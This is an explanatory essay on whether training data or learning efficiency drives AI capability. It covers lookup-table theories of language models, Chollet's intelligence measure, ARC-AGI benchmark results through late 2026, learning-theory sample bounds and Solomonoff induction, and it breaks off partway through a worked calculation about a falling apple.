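# Whether data or intelligence drives AI capability, and whether large models are lookup tables

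## The dispute and the basic terms

AI researchers disagree about how much of a system's ability comes from its training data. One camp defines intelligence as the ability to learn from little data, so a more intelligent learner needs fewer examples to reach the same skill. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) takes this idea to an extreme, describing a superintelligence that is considering general relativity by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. The opposing camp points to what has worked so far and argues that capability comes from giving general-purpose methods more data and more compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model).

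These positions conflict less than they seem to, since one is about what intelligence is and the other is about what has made machines capable. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) holds something like both in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. One definition of intelligence he offers is sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. He then argues that AI systems have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. He puts a leading model's training data at tens to hundreds of trillions of words and word-pieces, compared with about 200 million for a person growing up.

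Some people conclude from numbers like these that a language model must be a compressed lookup table. A lookup table is a stored list of inputs with their outputs, like a memorized times table, and it answers by finding the matching entry. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) sets out the theory that a language model can do only tasks that closely resemble something it trained on. Its premises are that language models have more training data than people and generalize worse, which implies that they do badly at rare tasks. Cunningham's example is "chmess", which is chess with altered rules. A typical language model should be far better at chess than at chmess, while a typical person might be only somewhat better. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* makes a claim about the inside of the model as well as its behaviour. It describes a trained network as "a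 kind of database" that is fixed when training ends and can only be used for retrieval.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large number of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results and passes a value to the next layer. Training finds good values for the parameters, without anyone writing rules of grammar into the system by hand.

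The network reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might give "be" the highest probability. To generate text, software picks a probable token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

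Training needs a score, and the score is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. For a text of N tokens the usual formula is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

where $t_i$ is the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the token adds 0.69 to the sum; if it gave it one in a hundred, 4.6. After each batch of text, an optimization procedure nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers judge progress by the loss on text they held back from training, because a model could lower its loss on the training text just by storing it.

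The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining. Olmo 3, a family of models from the research institute Ai2, is a convenient example because Ai2 (2025) released the whole dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens. In a description quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Ai2 says the text consists of web pages, scientific PDFs, code, mathematics problems with solutions, and encyclopedic writing. The *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary* lists two much smaller stages after that, one of 100 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, code and question-answering, and one of 50 to 100 billion that includes long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

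Posttraining turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first fine-tune it by training it further on a curated set of prompts with good responses, and then adjust it towards responses that people rank highly. Most recent interest is in another step, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model trains on its own attempts at tasks whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests. The model generates many attempts at one task, the checker marks each of them, and the training procedure makes the successful sequences more probable. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes preferring verifiable rewards where an objective check existed and using a second, trained model as judge where it did not.

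Dwarkesh describes this step as a way of turning compute into data. The developer runs the model repeatedly, uses a checker to find good examples, and trains on them. He adds that this works only if the model already has some chance of getting the task right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then $k$ attempts contain at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For a task the model gets right once in a thousand tries, a thousand attempts produce at least one success about 63% of the time. For a task it gets right once in a million tries, a thousand attempts do so only about 0.1% of the time, which leaves almost nothing to train on. Developers then have to raise the model's success rate some other way, and in Dwarkesh's account they do it by paying human experts for enormous numbers of worked examples.

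Unlike the stages described so far, in-context learning does not change the model's parameters. A user puts a few worked examples or some instructions into the prompt, and the model applies the pattern to a new case. At each layer, a component called attention mixes information from other tokens into the network's representation of each token, so examples earlier in the prompt alter the calculation that produces the answer. The effect does not carry over to a new conversation that lacks the examples.

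Part of the dispute is whether in-context learning counts as learning. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, the model collected millions of small text-processing programs during pretraining, and the prompt only retrieves one of them. If this account is right, in-context learning should fail on tasks that don't closely resemble any in the training data.

### Three quantities of data

Given these stages, "how much data does it need?" is three questions, and their answers differ by many orders of magnitude.

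Training Olmo 3 from scratch took about six trillion tokens. Adding one skill to an existing system takes far less data. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says that fine-tuning a model for a specific task takes thousands to millions of labelled examples. Dwarkesh reckons that each skill involves at least hundreds of human experts writing solutions and marking guides, with the model making hundreds to thousands of attempts at every practice task. Within a single task, the data is whatever the prompt contains, from a handful of examples to a book. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, cites an experiment on learning to translate an unfamiliar language from one grammar book.

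Much of the argument about sample efficiency switches between two comparisons, one of learning from nothing and one of adding a skill to existing knowledge. When Dwarkesh compares the words a person encounters in childhood with a pretraining corpus, he treats both learners as starting from nothing. Critics object that evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining for people. In one of his answers, Dwarkesh turns to adding a skill. Even if evolution accounts for the trillions of tokens, he says, an educated person does not need a hundred professors to pick up a new programming language, while a pretrained model does need something of the kind. This comparison is fairer because both learners start with a background, but evidence for a gap in one comparison is not automatically evidence for a gap in the other.

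In the reply *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, oneill c accepts the gap but objects that it measures "the wrong loop". The objection has some merit, because how wastefully developers make a model is a separate property from how efficiently the finished model learns. Gwern finds it puzzling that networks need such huge pretraining sets when they look roughly as sample-efficient as people in narrow, like-for-like comparisons. Distinguishing the two properties resolves part of the puzzle, because in-context learning happens after pretraining. Part of it remains, because Gwern's list of favourable comparisons also includes models that researchers trained from scratch on child-sized datasets.

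### Where the case for data comes from

The case for data began when two Microsoft researchers wanted to improve a grammar checker and wondered where to put their effort. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) trained four existing methods to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", using from one million to a billion words of text. Most of the field was then working with a million words or less. The task suited the experiment because edited text already contains the answers, so a program's choice can be checked against the hidden word. They tested on Wall Street Journal text and kept that newspaper out of the training corpus. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of text, so each tenfold increase produced a similar gain.

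They concluded that researchers "may want to reconsider the trade-off" between spending on algorithms and spending on corpora, and should put less weight on comparing methods trained only on small corpora. They conceded that few problems come with a billion free labels, and they also tried to generate labels automatically. Starting from a million correctly labelled words, they added text that a committee of ten classifiers had labelled unanimously. On "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million extra words, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million. A billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8%. So even in the founding experiment, the quality of the data mattered as well as the amount. A follow-up, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* (2002), reported that a billion words were still too few to settle the estimated frequencies of some individual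 words.

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), at Google, made the bolder claim in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data invariably beat elaborate models with less. Their main evidence was speech recognition and machine translation, two hard problems where people produce the training data in their ordinary work, by captioning broadcasts or translating official documents. Translation systems at the time were mostly large tables of memorized phrases, and their builders added general rules only where rules worked better than memorizing, as with dates and numbers. "Memorization is a good policy if you have a lot of training data," the three wrote. They thought that for many tasks, a billion or so examples come close to a closed set that covers what people need, without generative rules.

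The pro-data side recommended lookup tables before critics used the term against it. Applying the term to current models needs further argument, because Halevy and colleagues advised against summarizing data in a parametric model (one with a fixed set of parameters), and modern language models are parametric.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". It is the text people cite most often for the view that more data wins, but its claim is about computation. The argument is historical. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into their systems, which helps in the short term but eventually plateaus and even gets in the way. The breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. The argument rests on the falling price of computation, which favours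 methods that can use more of it.

Data plays a small part in most of Sutton's cases. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search and hardly any learning. The later successes in Go combined search with self-play, in which the program produces its own games. Only the speech recognition case explicitly involves large training sets. Sutton ends by asking for agents that can discover as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered", a goal that is hard to reconcile with training a system on the written record of human discoveries.

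Rogers (2026) bases an objection on this point in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. On her "soft" reading of Sutton, approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. On the "hard" reading, scale is all anyone needs. She doubts that language models support even the soft reading. Sutton was talking about the knowledge of the people who build the system, which leaves a loophole for the knowledge of the people who wrote the training text. A chess program can generate games for free, at uniform quality, and its developers can choose where it practises, but a language model's training text has to come from people. Sutton himself seems unsure. Rogers quotes his September 2025 remark that language models are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

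In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask defends human data on the grounds that learning everything from scratch would take an enormous amount of computation, much of which a model avoids by imitating people. That is a good reason to use human text, but in giving it Trask concedes Rogers's point that much of a model's capability comes from the text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a more serious difficulty for Rogers. It recreates something like the conditions of a game in mathematics and programming, where a checker can approve a solution that no person ever wrote. Rogers holds that synthetic text still depends on human data, because the model that generates it learned from people. This is true of the model's starting point, but the checker's verdicts add new information. Her objection is strongest for the subjects she has in mind, where human knowledge is a big part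 of the subject, as opposed to physics or abstract logic, because no program can check a claim about, for example, how people in some town greet each other.

### What drives capability, and what results

People on both sides tend to conflate two questions, though answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether data, compute, better methods or some mixture of these drives capability. The second is whether training produces a store of answers, a set of general procedures, or some of each.

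Millière and Buckner describe a closely related mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. An example is the argument that language models are pretrained to predict the next token, so that is all they do, and therefore they cannot reason. This mistakes the training objective for a complete description of what the model does. Inferring that a model is a lookup table from the size of its training corpus makes the same kind of leap, from how the model was made to how it works. *Against LLM Reductionism* grants that language models are lookup tables "in a sense", since they map inputs to outputs and often seem to rely on memorization. It objects to the assumptions people attach to the label, especially that such a system cannot generalize.

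High sample efficiency also does not rule out a lookup table. A telephone directory is a lookup table, and its sample efficiency on any number it lists is perfect, because the number has to be entered only once to be returned correctly from then on.

Banko and Brill's experiment contained an example of this independence. One of their four methods was a memory-based learner, which stores training cases and, in their version, looked only at the word before and the word after the gap. Two of the others, the perceptron and Winnow, adjusted numerical weights on features of the surrounding text. More text helped both kinds of method, so no one could have inferred from a rising curve which kind had produced it.

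## Intelligence defined as learning from few examples

François Chollet, whose textbook describes a trained network as a kind of database, formalized the sample-efficiency view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks. The definition accounts for the system's priors (what it knows or assumes before it practises), its experience, and how far the tasks go beyond what it practised.

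Chollet's main argument is that skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. Developers who know the task in advance can give a program as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. One of his examples is a program that stores a table of game situations, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar entry and plays that move. With unlimited training data, a developer could fill the table densely enough to beat any video game, but the program would be no better than before at situations unlike its entries. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were much like this. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beaten top players, but within days of its opening to the public, ordinary players had found reliable ways to beat it.

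Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in AI models. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, presumably using abilities that also help with learning other things.

### The terms of the definition

Chollet separates the learner from what it produces. A procedure that trains a network to play a game is a learner, and the finished network is a "skill program", which plays the game but learns nothing more.

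To put priors and experience on one scale, he measures both in bits of program. Let $K(s)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$, and $K(s \mid x)$ the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$ when it gets $x$ for free. Let $S$ be the shortest skill program that does a given task well enough. The learner's priors are the share of $S$ that it already contains at the start, when it is in state $L_0$:

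$$P = \frac{K(S)-K(S\mid L_0)}{K(S)}$$

Experience is the relevant new information that the training data offers the learner, added up over the steps of training. If the learner is in state $L_t$ when it receives data $d_t$, then

$$E = \frac{1}{K(S)}\sum_t \big[K(S\mid L_t)-K(S\mid L_t,d_t)\big]$$

The last ingredient is generalization difficulty. Let $R$ be the shortest program that would have done perfectly on the training situations. The difficulty is the share of $S$ that is still missing for someone who has both $R$ and the initial learner:

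$$G = \frac{K(S\mid R,L_0)}{K(S)}$$

Chollet then defines intelligence as

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\Big[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G}{P+E}\Big]$$

The average is over the tasks $T$ that matter for the comparison. The skill required on a task is $\theta_T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on reaching it. Each $C$ is a course of training that gets the learner to the required skill, and $p_C$ is its probability, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time gets a lower score.

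Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Two learners both start with 200 of those bits, the training examples contain another 300, and each learner has to work out the remaining 500, so $P = 0.2$ and $G = 0.5$. The first learner absorbs every fact the first time, so $E = 0.3$ and its ratio is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1, while the second has to see every fact ten times, so $E = 3$ and its ratio is 0.5/(0.2 + 3), or about 0.16.

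The formula doesn't include the number of training tokens. It counts only information relevant to the task, and most text on the web is irrelevant to any particular puzzle. So Dwarkesh's comparison of trillions of tokens with a childhood's worth of words doesn't translate directly into a difference in intelligence as Chollet defines it. A developer also can't improve a model's score just by counting experience from the end of pretraining, because that moves the relevant information from $E$ to $P$, and the formula adds the two. The formula can guide the design of tests, but nobody can calculate it, since no program can compute $K$ in general.

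Chollet's example of generalization difficulty bears on the argument about lookup tables, because in it a store of examples generalizes better than a compact rule. A learner has seen two labelled points on a line, "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15. One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if positive", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

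### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a measure with no separate term for data. After collecting some 70 definitions, they summarized intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ ranges over all computable environments, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives more weight to environments that a short program can describe. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, uses the same weighting.

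A slow learner loses only the reward it misses while learning. An agent whose designers built in the right behaviour gets the same score as one that learned it. In practice, a very high score would still require learning, because designers could not prepare an agent for every computable environment.

Chollet also rejects the idea of one absolute scale of intelligence. People do well on the tasks they evolved for and close variants, and badly on most others. For example, they find near-optimal short routes between a few points on a map, but do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when the goal is the longest route. He therefore wants to compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people.

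### How many examples a learner needs

Neither measure gives a number of examples. A standard result in learning theory does, in a simple setting. The learner has a finite set $H$ of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and it sees random examples from the same source that will later supply the test. It then picks any rule that fits all the examples. The number of examples that is enough is

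$$m=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $|H|$ is the number of candidate rules, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate we are willing to tolerate, and $\delta$ is the chance we accept of ending up with a rule worse than that.

A rule with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ agrees with a random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it agrees with all $m$ examples with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that at least one such rule agrees with all $m$ examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula.

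With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$ and $2^{1000}$ candidate rules, $m$ is 100 × (693.1 + 4.6), or about 70,000 examples. With $2^{20}$ candidates (about a million), it is 100 × (13.9 + 4.6), or about 1,850. The second learner needs 38 times fewer examples only because it considers fewer rules, and the guarantee holds only if the correct rule is among them.

So better priors can reduce the amount of data a learner needs. A better learning rule can too. The formula assumes that the learner takes whatever examples come. If the $2^{20}$ candidates are cut-off points along a line, a learner that can choose which points to ask about will halve the candidates with each answer, so 20 answers are enough. A learner can also do more computation per example. The formula leaves out the work of finding a rule that fits, which is easy with a million candidates and impossible by trial and error with $2^{1000}$.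 A learner without enough computation for that search may need extra data.

"Intelligence reduces the need for data" could mean any of these. The meanings have different implications for the dispute because a learner can get its priors from earlier data. Pretrained models get theirs this way, so a model that learns a new task from three examples might be evidence for either side.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

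Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a benchmark now known as ARC-AGI-1, to go with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The corpus has 400 training puzzles and 600 evaluation puzzles, 200 of which are private. The puzzles assume only what some psychologists call core knowledge, the basic expectations about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that people seem to be born with. The design is meant to start people and machines from similar prior knowledge, limit their experience to a few examples, and make every puzzle new to them.

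*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the two harder versions that followed. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format, but its puzzles require more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on a typical puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. The foundation tested over 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable.

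ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that work out unfamiliar environments by writing programs, the benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official testing and 55 private ones for competitions. Each level is scored by comparing the player's number of actions with a human baseline. The penalty is quadratic, so taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns about a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the baseline comes from about 500 members of the public and is the median number of actions among those who finished the level.

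This is close to measuring experience directly. But reasoning between moves isn't counted, so a model can use as much computation per action as its developer will pay for.

### The record of scores

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best competition score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. The breakthrough that year was test-time training, in which a solver further trains its network on a puzzle's own examples before answering. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, then did well where larger base models had not. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, base models still did poorly on the first version of ARC in March 2026. Good results came from using more computation on each puzzle, after more pretraining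 data had not been enough.

Progress on the second version was slow at first. The winner of the 2025 competition reached 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle, as ARC Prize reported. By mid-2026 the leading models were above 90%, and the third version lasted only six months. In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on it. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the later scores:

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
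|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 5 | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Part of the rise came from changing how the test ran. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's low score tripled when the model could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compact long histories. With these changes, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official setup. ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. The model scored 62.7% at a cost of about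 $26,000 with only the notes it chose to carry forward, and 99.9% for about $19,000 with its full reasoning state preserved. The gap persists in newer models. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% under the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. A low score on the games can therefore come from forgetting as well as from poor learning.

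With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more action-efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. In these games, a leading model now learns from less experience than a typical person does. But the model is much more expensive. The $19,000 works out at around $340 per game for the 55 semi-private games, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

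It is harder to tell what prior knowledge the models had. In 2019 Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, and he tried to choose puzzles that would be hard to generate automatically. The foundation now believes that both precautions failed for the first two versions. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and then train it on its own checked solutions. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This shows that the model's training included ARC material, but not how much that material helped.

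Inkling 2 Small's scores fit that suspicion. A model that could learn any new rule from a few examples should not score 81.7% on the second version and 2.55% on the third. Differences in memory between setups could explain some of the gap, and exploring a game is a different skill from inferring a rule from finished examples.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) provides better evidence of learning during the test. It describes a system that ran an open model without internet access and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The system did no training on the test games. Its agents tried short bursts of actions, kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had ruled out, and reused these files later. But some of the submissions used parameters that reinforcement learning had improved beforehand, so the system's skill at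 exploring was partly acquired before the test.

ARC Prize still does not consider the winning models generally intelligent. It notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world. The next version of its benchmark, which Faisal says is due in early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

### Small networks and visual priors

Some very small networks did surprisingly well on ARC with almost no data, while language models were scoring poorly. Isaac Liao's CompressARC does no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts with a random network and trains it on that puzzle alone, searching for the most compact description of the grids. ARC Prize reports that it solves about 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, 34% of the easier training puzzles, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's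 first prize for papers in 2025, has about seven million parameters and repeatedly revises its answer. It trains from scratch on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them, and scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

These scores have since become cheap to reproduce. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The network scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a 76-million-parameter network, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

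Both camps have trouble explaining these results. If capability came mainly from the quantity of training data, CompressARC should have scored close to zero. But if ARC measured general intelligence, a network that can only solve grid puzzles would be more intelligent than the much larger base models it beat. The formula can resolve this difficulty, since these networks are efficient over a very narrow range of tasks and their designers supplied some of the solution. CompressARC's architecture, for example, has symmetries of the grid built in. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, goes further in this direction. It has no neural network and combines hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge with an evolutionary search. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of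 a cent each.

Hu and colleagues (2025) identified one prior that matters a great deal in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* They treated each puzzle as a pair of images and trained a standard image-recognition network from scratch on ARC data. During training they resized the grids and moved them around a larger canvas so that the network would learn rules that don't depend on position or scale. Several such networks together solved about 60% of ARC-AGI-1, close to the average person's score. A language model usually receives the same grid as one long string of tokens, in which a cell and the cell directly below it can be dozens of tokens apart. The early failures of language models on ARC were therefore probably in part failures to process the grid's layout, which would make them weaker evidence about the models' reasoning than they seemed at the time.

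In the learning-theory formula, the image network starts with a smaller $H$. People also start with a small $H$. They took much longer to finish a video game when researchers redrew its objects to look unfamiliar.

### Whether the training history matters

Many people would call an agent intelligent if it can do a wide range of difficult things, however it learned to do them. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) discusses Chollet's definition in a dialogue. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity rather than a process. The other accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it is all that people mean by the word. The same intuition explains why OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol failed at simple puzzle games after it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

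Chollet replies that this confuses a process with its product. If an engineer solves an IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program can solve the puzzle, but the intelligence was the engineer's. Similarly, a trained network's skill is the product of learning, and we can't tell from the skill alone how well the system would handle something its developers had not prepared it for.

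This is convincing for a chess program but less so for a model that proves an open conjecture, since nobody could have put the answer in the training data. Chollet's side can still say that the model had enormous practice at mathematics. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly argues that reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of a field and a way to check answers, whereas human reasoning is not tied to particular fields. But when the paper appeared, those models scored below 1% on its games, and within months they were playing unfamiliar games more efficiently than people. By then the finished model was a good learner on Chollet's own test, even though the process that produced it was wasteful.

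The disagreement is partly about what the word "intelligence" should be used for. Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one, and he accepts that skill is the right measure when the goal is only to do a known task. Someone who wants a contract translated has no reason to care how many contracts the translator has read. Training history matters more when predicting how a system will do on a task it was not trained for.

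## How little data an ideal reasoner would need

However intelligent a learner is, it cannot get more information from its data than the data contains. Probability theory makes this limit precise, and the limit is so high that some people expect a superintelligence to learn an enormous amount from very little data.

### Bits of evidence

A Bayesian reasoner starts by giving each hypothesis a probability. After each observation, the reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how probable the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the observation would be impossible under a hypothesis, that hypothesis's probability drops to zero.

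Suppose every hypothesis predicts with certainty whether the next observation will be 0 or 1, and the hypotheses that predict 1 hold a share $q$ of the probability. The reasoner expects a 1 with probability $q$, which would eliminate the other $1-q$. It expects a 0 with probability $1-q$, which would eliminate $q$. The share it expects to eliminate is therefore

$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

On average, one bit rules out at most half of the probability, and it rules out half only when the probability is split evenly between hypotheses that predict 0 and hypotheses that predict 1. A single bit can sometimes rule out more. If hypotheses predicting 0 held 99% of the probability and a 1 arrives, all of that 99% is ruled out, but the reasoner gave a 1 only a 1% chance of arriving.

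Picking out one of $N$ equally likely hypotheses takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, even if every bit rules out half of the remaining hypotheses. For a billion hypotheses, that is 30 bits. A weaker reasoner that rules out only a quarter of the remaining hypotheses with each bit would need 72.

These figures are for the best case. As *That Alien Message* points out, a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity gives no information about it.

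### Solomonoff induction

Real problems don't come with a finite list of equally likely hypotheses. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed including every hypothesis that a computer program can express and giving more weight to shorter programs. The probability of a sequence of data $x$ is then

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer, $p$ ranges over the programs whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. To predict the next bit, the method compares $M$ for the data followed by a 0 with $M$ for the data followed by a 1.

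This method makes few mistakes. Suppose a program $K$ bits long generates the data. That program contributes $2^{-K}$ to the sum however long the data gets, so $M(x)$ never falls below $2^{-K}$. But each time the method gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, $M$ shrinks by at least half, so this can happen at most $K$ times. If a 1,000-bit program produces trillions of bits of output, the method will guess wrong on at most 1,000 of them.

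A similar bound holds for random data, if a $K$-bit program can compute the true probabilities. Let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that bit $t$ is a 1, given the bits before it, and $M_t$ the probability that the method gives. Then, up to a constant that depends on the choice of computer,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}K$$

so the total squared error over an endless sequence is at most about $0.35K$.

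The bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. Two programs can produce the same bits for a long time before they differ, and no data can distinguish them until then. $K$ also depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds or subtracts a constant, which makes no difference over trillions of bits but can matter a great deal over a few dozen.

Nobody can build this reasoner, because no program can carry out the method. If one could, a slightly longer program could run it and repeatedly output the bit it rated less probable. The method would then mispredict every bit of a sequence that a fixed-length program generates, which contradicts the bound. The method cannot be computed because some programs run forever without producing another bit, and no general procedure can identify all of them. Approximations that limit running time are possible, but there are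 about $10^{301}$ programs of 1,000 bits to try.

### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* uses Solomonoff induction as its standard of what is possible. In the story, Earth's average IQ is 140, and the stars begin to change brightness, one each second. Over a month and a half, the changes encode 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns. Scientists work out that the grid is probably a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More grids arrive at ten-year intervals. By the third, the scientists have a good theory of how the objects move, and the fourth adds little. Humanity eventually concludes that the senders are running Earth as a simulation, so its people are in the position of an AI that thinks much faster than its makers.

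Yudkowsky then claims that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but it would be "under direct consideration". The superintelligence might even guess it from a single frame that showed a bent blade of grass. Yudkowsky would also bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come close to using its sensory data efficiently.

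The argument assumes that general relativity is simple enough to have a reasonable prior probability, that the frames contain evidence about it, and that computing power is not a limit.

The premise about computation is false if it means carrying out Solomonoff induction. Yudkowsky's description of the theoretical limit assumes infinite computing power, enough to simulate every possible universe with simple physics. But proposing general relativity takes much less computing power, since Einstein did it with a human brain.

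The simplicity of general relativity is harder to judge. Its equations fit on one line, but in Solomonoff's scheme a hypothesis is a program that has to reproduce the pixels, so it must describe the camera, the light and the apple as well as a law of motion. Other programs contain the same description with a cruder law, such as "things accelerate downwards at a constant rate". If general relativity makes a program 1,000 bits longer than one of these and predicts the pixels no better, that program is less probable by a factor of $2^{1000}$.

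An ideal reasoner gives every computable hypothesis some probability from the start, so the probability of general relativity was above zero before the first frame and still is. If "under consideration" only means having some probability, the claim is true, but it would be true without the frames of the apple. The frames matter only if they raise the probability of general relativity compared with its rivals.

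The apple's motion can't do this. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and the apple is at rest in the first. It falls 0.5 cm by the second frame and 2.2 cm by the third. If $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the three distances fallen and $\Delta t$ is the time between frames, the acceleration is

$$a=\frac{y_2-2y_1+y_0}{\Delta t^2}=\frac{2.18-2(0.545)+0}{(1/30)^2}\approx 981\ \text{cm/s}^2$$

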